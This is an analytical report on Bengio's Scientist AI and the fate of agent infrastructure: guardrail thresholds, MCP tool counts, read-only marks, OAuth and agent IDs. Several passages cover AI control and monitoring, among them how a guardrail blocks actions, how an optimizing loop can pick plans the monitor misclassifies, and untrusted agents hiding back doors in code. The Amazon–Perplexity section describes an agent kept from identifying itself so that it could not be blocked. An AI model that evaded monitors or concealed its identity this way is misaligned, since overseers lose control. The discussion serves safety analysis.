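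Scientist AI would help researchers find out whether a superintelligent agent can be made reliably safe, and if so how, but here too people would do the work. Bengio and colleagues don't want to rely on an untrusted agent for this research, because it might propose code with hidden back doors. If the researchers found a way to make such agents safe, agents would return, and an idle payment system might get customers again. Few companies would maintain an idle system through a long wait, but keeping a shared protocol's specification available would cost little.

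Only the guardrail use keeps agents at work throughout.

### How the guardrail decides

The guardrail acts between an agent's decision and its effect. In Bengio and colleagues' design it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as paying a supplier.
2. Scientist AI generates plausible readings of the safety rule that applies.
3. It estimates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them.
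4. If that probability is above a threshold that people have fixed in advance, the software blocks the action.

The second step makes the guardrail more likely to block an action when a rule is vague. Suppose the office has told its agent to use "reputable suppliers". That could mean any registered business, or only firms the office has bought from before. A first order from a new supplier would break the rule under the second reading, so the guardrail would stop it until the manager wrote a clearer rule.

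The later safety paper from Bengio replaces the simple probability with a comparison. Scientist AI estimates the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an output, and again if it withholds it. The rule measures both in log-odds,

log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

and blocks the output if the increase reaches a threshold α. The paper states the rule for Scientist AI's own predictions, but it can be applied to an agent's actions as well.

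Let the harm be that the office loses more than $300 this month. The agent has found unusually cheap paper and proposes to send a new supplier $380 by bank transfer. Scientist AI puts the chance of the loss at 6% if the payment goes through and 1% if it doesn't. The increase is

ln(0.06 ÷ 0.94) − ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 1.84.

If the office has set α at 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the software blocks the payment and asks the manager. An order from the usual supplier might raise the chance of the loss only from 1% to 1.2%. That adds 0.18, which is below α, so the order goes through.

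Log-odds give strange results for everyday purchases. An action that raises a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds and fails the test, while one that raises a risk from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44 and passes. The measure suits rare catastrophes, where a tenfold increase is alarming even if the risk remains small. An office would probably also want a simple cap on the probability.

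The same test can stop Scientist AI from answering a question. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design, describes a user who asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. Scientist AI puts the chance of success at 55%, but it withholds this figure from the user because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm.

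Blocking an agent's action may be unsafe, even though withholding an answer usually isn't. Bengio notes that an agent therefore needs a cautious default for when the guardrail refuses. For a paper order, the default can be to ask the manager, but a self-driving car at full speed needs a better default than doing nothing.

Small risks can also add up. If each order has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious loss, and the guardrail allows every one, then over 200 independent orders the chance of at least one such loss is

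1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Bengio suggests that a system could have a total risk budget to divide among its actions. To track that budget, the office needs a record of what the agent has already done, and Scientist AI can't keep one because it has no memory between questions. An agent ID that links each order to the agent would help provide the record. The guardrail would then be a new use for identity systems, though the view doesn't depend on this.

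### Where the guardrail attaches

Scientist AI would fit most naturally in the oversight layer that Chan and colleagues describe. That layer has a monitor, which detects when an agent needs outside intervention, and an interface through which someone can reject the agent's action or supply missing information. In the first run of the errand, that person was the manager. Chan and colleagues write that a trusted automated system could replace her, especially if the monitor flags many actions. Scientist AI's estimates could determine which actions the monitor flags, and with a fixed threshold, software could reject an action without waiting for her.

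The saving could be large. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a month and the manager spends two minutes checking each one. At $40 an hour, her time costs about $1,333. If a guardrail checks every order for five cents and passes only 20 to her, the total falls to about $77. But Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could make it expensive. At $1 per check, the total would be about $1,027, eliminating most of the saving. Chan and colleagues warn that a cheaper monitor may be less effective.

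An oversight layer should be easier to adopt than most agent infrastructure because it helps its owner even if nobody else has one, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other companies recognize it. A supplier or a bank could also run its own guardrail on the agents that contact it.

After an order passes the guardrail, the agent still has to prove whom it acts for, stay within its ordinary spending limit and present a mandate. Identity, permission and payment systems therefore keep their value and may even gain some. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. If guardrails made insurers and companies more willing to let agents spend money, payment systems would have more business.

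But the agents keep their value too. In Teece's terms, Scientist AI used as a guardrail is a complement to agents, as repair shops are to cars. A company that buys it for this purpose has not switched to advice-only AI, so its experience would be weak evidence of what happens to the assets of a company that does. Bengio and colleagues present the guardrail as a precaution in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks. They would prefer AI development to focus on systems that don't act.

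### A predictor with a short program attached

The assets could also remain useful if the non-agentic AI became part of an agent. Suppose the office has only Scientist AI, and an employee writes a short program that queries it. For each of three options, the program has the AI estimate the probability that the office will have ten boxes of paper by Friday for under $400. The AI gives 0.7 for ordering from the first supplier, 0.9 for ordering from the second and 0.1 for waiting. The program orders from the second supplier and includes the delivery record in its next query. The office now has a system that pursues a goal by buying things, even though the AI inside it only estimates probabilities.

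This objection to non-agentic AI is much older than Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that advanced AI could work as a tool, much as Google Maps does. Google Maps calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would best serve some aim, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool presents the result to a person. His comparison shows how useful a tool could be, but also how little someone would have to add to turn one into an agent.

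The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to add it. Agents have an economic advantage wherever speed matters, because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on. If he is right, companies that keep their AI as a tool will have a less intelligent system and will also lose the manager's six minutes.

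Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They argue that removing any one of intelligence, goals or the ability to act should prevent most of the ways people could lose control of AI. Their design restricts both goals and the ability to act, so that if one restriction fails the other still holds. The office's program undoes both restrictions, because its question gives the AI a goal and the supplier's ordering tool lets it act.

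Even so, the combination differs from an ordinary agent. A chess program that only grades moves becomes a player once someone always plays the move with the highest grade, but it would give the same grades if that person always played the worst move. Likewise, Scientist AI should give the second supplier 0.9 whether the office's program picks the highest number or the lowest. By contrast, when developers train an agent on results, they select its outputs for their effects.

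LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* draws a related distinction between implicit agency and explicit agency, in which someone has wrapped a system in a loop. LawZero wants any agency to be in code that people can inspect. An auditor could find the $400 limit by reading the office's program, but would have much more trouble finding a goal hidden inside a neural network. A visible goal can still be bad, though. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back some dangers of agents, because the plan most likely to reach a goal might exploit a loophole in the safety rules.

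There are also ways to restrict agency without removing it. Bengio and colleagues mention giving an AI narrow knowledge, a short planning horizon or a limited range of actions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then set limits for each field, and insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. A purchasing agent that knows only about office supplies and plans one order at a time still needs an ordering tool and a mandate, so rules of this kind would leave far less of the infrastructure unused than a ban on AI that acts.

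### Saving the assets and losing the safety case

The office's program would use the ordering tool, the agent ID and the mandate again. Its effect on Scientist AI's safety case is less obvious, because that case is about how developers train the predictor.

Bengio calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never giving an answer. The main theorem is

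chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper groups predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but doesn't measure either.

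The reason for a small R is that the harms in question would take many coordinated errors. Bengio's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Real errors would not be independent, and the theorem doesn't assume they are. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

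Attaching the office's program weakens the first reason. A manager who reads a bad prediction may notice that something is wrong, but the program pays anyway, so one error can cause a loss that would otherwise have taken several. The program also chooses the plan with the highest estimate, so if it compares thousands of plans, it will tend to pick plans that the predictor overrates. Some of these may be harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

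A search like this also makes flaws in the definition of harm matter more. Bengio observes that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. An imperfect definition is enough for the safety paper, which uses it only in the guardrail and the analysis. But the office's program would search for high-scoring plans that the guardrail allows, including any harmful ones that the definition misses.

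The second reason holds only if the purchasing department does not interfere with the training process. Bengio's conditions forbid developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by what happened after people used them. A purchasing department would be tempted to keep whichever version had saved the most money. This would select the predictor for its consequences, and the department would no longer have the same reason to expect a small C. It could still record its deliveries and use them in a later training run, as long as the new predictor is rewarded only for explaining them.

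The combination would therefore preserve the assets but fall outside the present safety case, which leaves agents built on the predictor to future work. It might still be safer than an ordinary agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants strong guarantees from a guardrail should also constrain the agent it checks, and that a Scientist AI turned into an agent would be a good place to start. The combination would still need its own safety case, and their suggestion is a reason to develop one.

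### What LawZero is working on

LawZero's main publications in 2026 set out the design and the argument for its safety. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system in which a neutral estimator checks the ideas of a separate generator. The generator can be creative, and even misleading, because the estimator checks its output. Bengio's safety paper, published in the summer, requires developers to separate established facts in the training text from claims that someone has made, but it doesn't provide a finished method for doing so. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is still under way and that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales.

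LawZero now puts the guardrail first among the three uses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety paper, presents Scientist AI as a way to monitor frontier AI systems before adding that it could speed up research. This order is weak evidence, and a LawZero job advertisement puts scientific discovery first. Patriquin's reporting is more informative. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and its immediate goal was a tool that attaches to existing AI models as a guardrail. It was also considering partnerships with AI companies such as Cohere.

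This first tool may not have the safety properties described in the theory. Bengio and colleagues originally proposed adapting an existing language model into an early guardrail and training a full Scientist AI from scratch later. The adapted model would have learned partly by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid. It could still help catch a suspicious bank transfer, but Bengio's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

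LawZero's current priorities are good for owners of agent infrastructure, because its first customers would probably be companies that run or build agents, and it says its current research includes "agentic extensions" of the predictor. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that it might eventually offer a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. If that model only gave advice, its users would have to place their own orders.

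## Agent-facing APIs and the share of tools that only read

If customers went back to placing their own orders, a supplier's ordering tool would go unused, but an advice-only AI in the loose sense would still use the supplier's search tool. How much companies stand to lose on such interfaces therefore depends partly on what share of the tools only read information, as the search tool does, rather than act on the customer's behalf.

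### How a model finds and calls a tool

Most MCP servers are thin wrappers around a web API, according to *DADL* (2026), which proposes a language for describing tools. A web API is the interface through which other programs already use a company's service. For each tool, the MCP server publishes a name, a plain-language description and an input format listing the values the tool needs.

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the next steps. The application running the AI fetches the list of tools and gives it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The application sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model, which can answer the user or make another call.

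Developers can also mark how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) explains the four standard marks, which show whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Base MCP, a server for the Base blockchain network, has some tools that only read and others that make changes. Stein gives the tool names and functions below, but the inputs and marks are illustrative.

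| | `get_balance` | `send_transaction` |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Checks a wallet's balance | Sends ether or other tokens |
| Inputs | Wallet address | Recipient's address and amount |
| Only reads | Yes | No |
| Destructive | Does not apply | Yes |
| Safe to repeat | Yes | No, it would pay twice |
| Reaches outside systems | Yes | Yes |

The marks are optional, and if a tool has none, the application should assume that it changes things, perhaps destructively. The marks can also be wrong, because a server can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A company that needs certainty has to limit what the AI's login or network connection allows.

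Software can already use these marks to restrict an agent to reading. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a gateway sits between the agent and the systems of a simulated company, which is read-only. The gateway treats a call to any MCP tool without the read-only mark as an attempt to write. A real company could put a similar gateway in front of its purchasing agent and get something close to a loose advice-only AI, without changing the model or rebuilding any tools. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, about 17% of users already turn on GitHub's read-only mode, a similar restriction.

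### Two measures of the same tools

Stein found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. After he removed duplicates, servers with no stars, and projects that were not servers, 19,388 remained. He then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each of their 177,436 tools as perception, reasoning or action, based on the tool's name, description and inputs.

Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with 81% of its labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements may have been over whether to choose perception or reasoning, which makes no difference here because a loose advice-only AI could use both.

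To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, two sites where developers get software packages. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. The shares for the whole period depend heavily on what is counted:

| Type of tool | Share of tools published | Share of downloads |
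|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

A loose advice-only AI could therefore use 64% of the published tools, but those tools account for only 35% of downloads.

Downloads seem the better guide to value, since an unused tool is worth little. But developers download whole servers, so Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two perception tools and eight action tools, this method attributes 80% of its use to action, even if its users only read with it. The rise to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but it doesn't show that most of what agents do is action.

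The 13 most popular servers on NPM received 79% of the downloads there, so changing the tools on one of them could noticeably shift the overall share. Downloads were still concentrated in December 2026, when AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* attributed about 65% of measured installs to ten listings.

The count of published tools has the opposite problem, because it gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a popular product. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that users install through NPM, and tried to start each one once without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Only 49% responded properly, while 13% needed credentials and 37.5% failed to start.

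Many of the tools that do work duplicate one another. Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail, and 98.5% of the tools they sorted had at least one apparent substitute. If agents stopped sending email, the owners of all 18 would lose something, but the total loss would be much smaller than the loss of 18 separate inventions.

Building a tool has also become easier. Stein searched each project's history for signs of AI help, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author. In January 2025, 6% of new servers had such signs in their first month. By February 2026 the share was 62%. This is probably an undercount, because code copied from a chatbot leaves no trace. Stein also suggests that agents may come to write tools as they need them and never publish them. That would leave fewer lasting tools to go unused, although an advice-only AI would need a person to install whatever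 it wrote.

Both of Stein's measures lean heavily toward software development, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so they are much less informative about purchasing departments. The download figures also leave out servers that a company hosts itself, including many of the ready-made connectors that people add to a chatbot. This omission has become more important. Afsar found that hosted-only servers grew from 43% to 50% of the official registry between July 14 and August 22, 2026, overtaking install-only servers.

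### Newer counts and the read-only mark

The number of tools has grown greatly since Stein's study. By October 2026 Tang and colleagues had extracted 1,328,233 tools from public code, about seven and a half times as many. They classify only 15% as software development, but they have separate categories for infrastructure, data and the web, and Stein would probably count much of this as IT. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads in a month of the kits developers use to build with MCP, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Neither source separates tools that only read from tools that act.

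Trofimov and Novikov (2026) come closer in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, which also covers the hosted servers that Stein's downloads miss. In July 2026 they requested the tool list from every hosted server in the official registry, and 4,838 servers returned a total of 98,291 tools. At least 52.8% of these tools were marked read-only.

That figure owes a lot to a single publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every mark on all of them. Without it, at least 26% of the tools were marked read-only and 47.2% had no marks at all. Among the other publishers' tools that had any marks, the read-only share was therefore at least

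26.0 ÷ (100 − 47.2) ≈ 49%.

This figure is a minimum because it counts only read-only tools whose developers also filled in the destructive mark, though they didn't need to. It falls between Stein's 35% and 64%. Developers who bother with marks may build different tools from those who don't, so this is only a rough check, but it doesn't support the idea that nearly all hosted tools are for taking action.

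A company whose gateway allowed only tools marked read-only would get less than this. Its AI might be able to use little more than a quarter of the tools from those publishers, because the gateway would also block every unmarked search tool. Adding a mark takes one line of code, as Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples* shows for a tool that deletes a user account. Developers who still maintain their servers could easily add the missing marks, but companies would still have to decide whose marks to trust.

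### What agents do with their tools

Records of individual calls avoid the main problem with downloads. *EPISTEME* (2026) logged 6,998 calls in 400 completed runs by coding agents, which had to declare the purpose of each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Only 30% of the calls changed anything. The agents used most of the rest to read code and run tests.

Stein's categories would give a very different answer for the same runs, because he classifies tools that run commands or edit files as action tools. Shell commands and file edits together made up

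(3,714 + 1,989) ÷ 6,998 ≈ 81%

of the calls. So the share of action is 30% by what the agents did and 81% by what their tools allowed them to do. A company restricting AI to advice has to care about the larger number, since a shell that can read a file can also delete it. It would have to replace the shell with narrower tools that only read. In this case advice-only AI would need infrastructure that agents can do without.

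Some of the reading also happens only because the AI makes changes. One of the two models ran a check immediately after 73% of its code changes. If a person made the changes, the AI could still check them, but there would be fewer to check because the person would work more slowly.

If an AI isn't allowed to act, the order of the calls affects how much time a person must spend on the task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that in several test set-ups, reading made up 60–80% of calls in the first quarter of a task and almost none in the last quarter. An AI could do most of the reading in such a task and then hand over to a person once. The other model in *EPISTEME* would be much harder to replace in this way, because about 40% of its steps from one call to the next went back and forth between changing code and testing it, so a person would have to step in repeatedly.

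Office work may involve more reading than programming does. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. As an example of a request that needs several calls, it describes ChatGPT preparing for a meeting by checking a calendar, finding Slack messages and emails, and opening documents. A loose advice-only AI could do all of that. But the foundation gives no breakdown of the calls, and the mix may have changed since, because OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's support to tools that act.

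### Why acting needs more from a tool

If the connection fails, an agent can easily repeat a catalogue search, but repeating an order is much harder. An agent that orders 12 boxes of paper and gets no reply doesn't know whether the order went through. If it orders again, the office may receive 24 boxes. If it assumes the order succeeded, the office may receive none. If it asks for a refund, it may be requesting money back for an order that never went through.

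Trofimov and Novikov list eight kinds of failure when agents act through other companies' tools. Some occur even when every call succeeds. In one of their examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through, for a total of 1,600 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. An AI that only collected price quotes would have found the overspend before anyone paid.

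Preventing these failures requires extra features, such as an order number that lets the supplier recognize a repeated request, or a way to hold a hotel room while the agent checks the total. MCP's standard marks can't fully express what is needed to prevent any of the eight failures. Individual developers can add their own solutions, but an agent has to learn each one separately.

The shared standard therefore lacks much of the infrastructure that AI needs only to act, and some of what companies have announced doesn't work yet. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) tested Agentverse, a platform built for agents to find, message and pay one another. Its documentation listed about 204 functions that outside programs could call, of which 29 worked fully with a standard access key. Switching to advice-only AI would leave less infrastructure unused today than it would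 after companies had built the missing parts.

A server's read-only tools may also keep most of their value without its action tools. About 58% of the servers in Stein's study have at least one action tool, and most servers mix types of tool. The supplier's search tool would still bring in sales, as long as customers could buy the paper on the supplier's website.

### Agents that use ordinary websites

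Agents can also order through that website, with tools such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an AI operate a web browser.

Stein calls tools like this general-purpose, because they give an agent access to an open environment such as the web or a whole computer. Narrow-purpose tools work only with a particular service, as a Ticketmaster search does. General-purpose tools are 14% of those published but 45% of downloads, and browser and computer control drove most of the growth in action tools. About 94% of general-purpose downloads involve action. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the narrow-purpose use is action, in percentages of all downloads:

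action through general-purpose tools = 0.94 × 45.4 ≈ 42.7

action through narrow-purpose tools = 64.8 − 42.7 = 22.1

share of narrow-purpose downloads without action = (54.6 − 22.1) ÷ 54.6 ≈ 60%.

Under a loose definition of advice-only, an advice-only AI could use 35% of all the tools people download, but about 60% of those built for a particular service. The estimate is rough because general-purpose tools include ones that run code as well as browsers, and human checkers agreed with only 72% of the labels for generality, with a kappa of 0.3. Still, the difference is large, and it weakens the claim that interfaces built for AI are valuable only when AI acts. Agents seem to do much of their acting through software that companies built for people.

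The supplier's ordering tool therefore looks specialized rather than cospecialized. It gives an agent only a modest advantage over an advice-only AI whose user completes the checkout herself.

People also seem to use browser agents for work for which developers have built few special tools. Stein compares his figures with data on Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 30% of Comet queries in 2025, compared with 92% of MCP downloads. The comparison shows that people use browser agents for many kinds of work, but it doesn't separate requests to summarize a page from requests to book a flight, so it doesn't show how many purchases the agents complete.

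A browser is also hard to restrict to reading. The click that opens a product page and the click that pays for the product can go through the same tool, so a company can't allow one and block the other by tool name. Stein similarly argues, in discussing governance, that a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk, while a browser can download both a necessary file and a virus. With narrow-purpose tools, the office could allow `search_catalogue` and block `place_order`. A rule against action could therefore push companies away from browsers and toward more specialized tools for reading.

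### Content written for AI systems

Some of what companies prepare for AI is just information, which MCP puts in a separate category called resources. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation, a resource has an address, a file type, a size and a description that can help a model understand its contents. Applications can use the size to estimate how much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) the resource would fill. A supplier could publish its delivery times and returns policy as a resource. Some websites also offer an `llms.txt` file, a short guide to their pages written for language models.

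Such content is among the most general-purpose assets that companies build for AI. It is as useful for advice as for action, since an AI needs delivery times whether it chooses a supplier itself or recommends one to a manager. Much of it also has older uses. Search engines, for example, have long read the prices and stock levels that shops label in the code of their pages.

The same is true of good tool directories. Tang and colleagues tested whether grouping tools by what they do helped four models complete tasks. All four did better than with a flat list, by up to 12 percentage points when there were many tools to choose from. An advice-only AI choosing among hundreds of price searches would face the same problem.

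An AI that only advises, in the strict sense, would have no use for the directory or any of its tools, whether for perception or action, so the difference between 35% and 64% would no longer matter. Written content would keep more of its value, because developers could include it in training data, or the office manager could copy the supplier's delivery times into her question. Copying is easier from a clean page of text than from a website full of menus.

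## Identity and permission systems when a person carries out the act

When an AI orders twelve boxes of paper, the supplier wants to know which agent it is, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to buy the paper. The OpenID Foundation develops standards for logging in to websites and apps. South's October 2025 report for the foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, combines these questions into the central one for any online service: whether this agent may take this action for this person or company now.

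If the manager places the order herself, the supplier can get most of this from her login, and the systems that companies are building for agents may add little. But an advice-only AI that reads the office's negotiated prices also has to show whom it is reading for, and checking this takes much the same software as checking an agent that places orders.

### Binding, certificates and IDs

Chan and colleagues divide the job among three kinds of infrastructure. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, so the supplier knows whom it can hold to the order. A trusted intermediary could keep the manager's name private and release it only after a dispute, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. The link could also be evidence that the agent made a contract on the office's behalf.

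Certification can cover an agent's properties, such as which tools it has, how much independence its owner allows it, and whether it deletes confidential data after use. A certificate's value depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. There is evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Checking the work can sometimes replace a certificate. For example, a customer who gets code from an unknown agent can run tests on it.

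An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent. Two offices may use the same AI product with different users, tools and histories, so each copy would have its own ID. If the purchasing agent creates twenty smaller agents to collect quotes, an ID can connect their activity to the original. An ordinary access token can't do this, because it works with only one service. Chan and colleagues write that any AI system could have an ID, but that IDs could be far more useful for agents because agents act in the world.

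### How the manager lends an agent her access

Developers of MCP have settled on OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the OAuth standard, for giving agents access to accounts. In the paper errand, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's application identifies itself to the supplier's authorization server, which handles logins and permissions. The server shows the manager a login page.
2. The manager logs in and sees what the application wants to do, such as read the office's prices and place orders. She agrees.
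3. The server gives the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token. To make the exchange, it must prove that it knows a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The token has a scope, which lists what the application may do, and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away.
5. Whenever the agent calls one of the supplier's tools, the supplier's software checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired, and that its scope covers the request.
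6. The software logs the request. The manager can revoke the agent's access if something looks wrong.

If an agent whose token covers only prices tries to place an order, the supplier's software refuses. This is safer than telling the agent not to order anything, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

Little of this is specific to AI. South treats an agent as a client application and considers the long experience with OAuth on websites and phones a good starting point. The difficulties grow as agents become more independent. MCP's early approach let any application register itself with a server automatically, which left companies with many clients they couldn't trace to a developer. As of October 2025, MCP also had no complete standard for cases where a server has to log in to another company's system to finish the agent's request.

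The manager may also be away when the agent needs her approval. An agent working overnight may find that the best order costs $450, which is over her limit. A standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets it send a request to her phone and continue with other work until she answers.

A valid token shows that the manager let the agent place orders, but not that she wanted these twelve boxes. South contrasts this with ordinary software, where clicking a button leaves a clear record of the user's intent. An agent may be working from a forwarded email or a photograph of an invoice, and it has to infer what its user meant. When the manager fills the basket and clicks "Pay" herself, the supplier doesn't have to worry that an agent misunderstood her.

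### What companies have deployed

Some employers now manage agents in the same directory as their staff. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for instance, gives agents their own accounts, so an IT department can see what each agent has access to and close its account when the work ends. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, count it among the tools making agents easier to identify and manage. But they argue that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, or whether the person who authorized it had the right to do so. They also believe that most organizations have agents running without approval, and a directory can't control an agent that isn't listed in it.

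Agents that visit other companies' websites need an identity those companies can check. Programs usually identify themselves with a user-agent string, a short line of text that any program can copy. A web signature is harder to fake because the company running the agent signs each request with a private key, and the website verifies the signature with a matching public key that the company publishes.

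ERC-8004 is more open, letting anyone register an agent on a public blockchain. It has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about them, and checks on their work. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. By September 1, the identity registry held 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains, according to Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*.

This may be less of a loss than it seems, because many of the entries may not represent working agents. On BNB Chain, which has most of the registrations, the average address registered 1.2 agents. Shen and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with people creating many wallets in the hope of receiving free tokens. On Avalanche, just 54 addresses registered about 1,800 agents. Only 21,872 addresses wrote all 505,567 feedback entries, and a single address wrote every feedback entry on the Gnosis blockchain.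 Since anyone can cheaply register an agent or leave feedback, an entry proves little except that someone created it.

Agents also seem to work without some of the available permission systems. Newer Ethereum standards let an owner give an agent limited authority that the owner can withdraw. Shen and colleagues found references to these standards in only two of 560 software projects, and concluded that most agents still use their operator's wallet or an unrestricted key.

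Standards bodies are still working out what agents need. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on AI agents, and OpenID Foundation (2026) replied in March. The foundation described a gap between what users and agents expect and what developers have implemented, and said its work would focus on closing the gap.

### Amazon and the agent that did not identify itself

A lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser suggests that agents can often shop without an ID. If they couldn't, agents and ID systems would depend on each other.

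Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet's shopping agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and making security risks harder to manage. Amazon cited reports that attackers could take over the agent and steal users' data.

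Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit court of appeals paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and overturned it on August 4.

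The decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

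This fits Chan and colleagues' point about user logins. Under the anti-hacking laws, the customer's login was enough to establish who had accessed the site, and the Assistant's refusal to identify itself didn't change the result.

However, the ruling is narrow. Cooley notes that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent or one that contacts the website directly from its developer's servers. The court also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

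Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

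Developers therefore have a reason to avoid agent IDs, since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Websites could offer agents something in return for an ID. Chan and colleagues suggested separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher request limits, which websites could require an ID to enter. They warned that there might be little time to encourage the use of these channels, because agents could soon become good at using ordinary websites. Comet and Muse now shop on those websites. Amazon blocked Muse without an ID, so websites can recognize at least some agents in other ways.

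In Teece's terms, agent IDs look more specialized than cospecialized, because they depend on agents, which can often work without them. That could change if Amazon wins its dispute over its terms of service and other large shops start requiring identification.

### What is left when the manager clicks

When the manager places the order with her own login, as in the second run of the errand, the agent's ID, ordering permission and spending limit serve no purpose. Overnight approval requests also stop, because no order goes out while she is asleep.

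Read permissions and some certificates are still useful for an AI that only advises. A hospital might want proof that the system deletes patient records after reading them, even if the system can't prescribe anything.

A certificate showing that the AI has no action tools would be less useful than a read-only token, because the supplier that issues the token can enforce the restriction on its own systems without trusting whoever signed the certificate.

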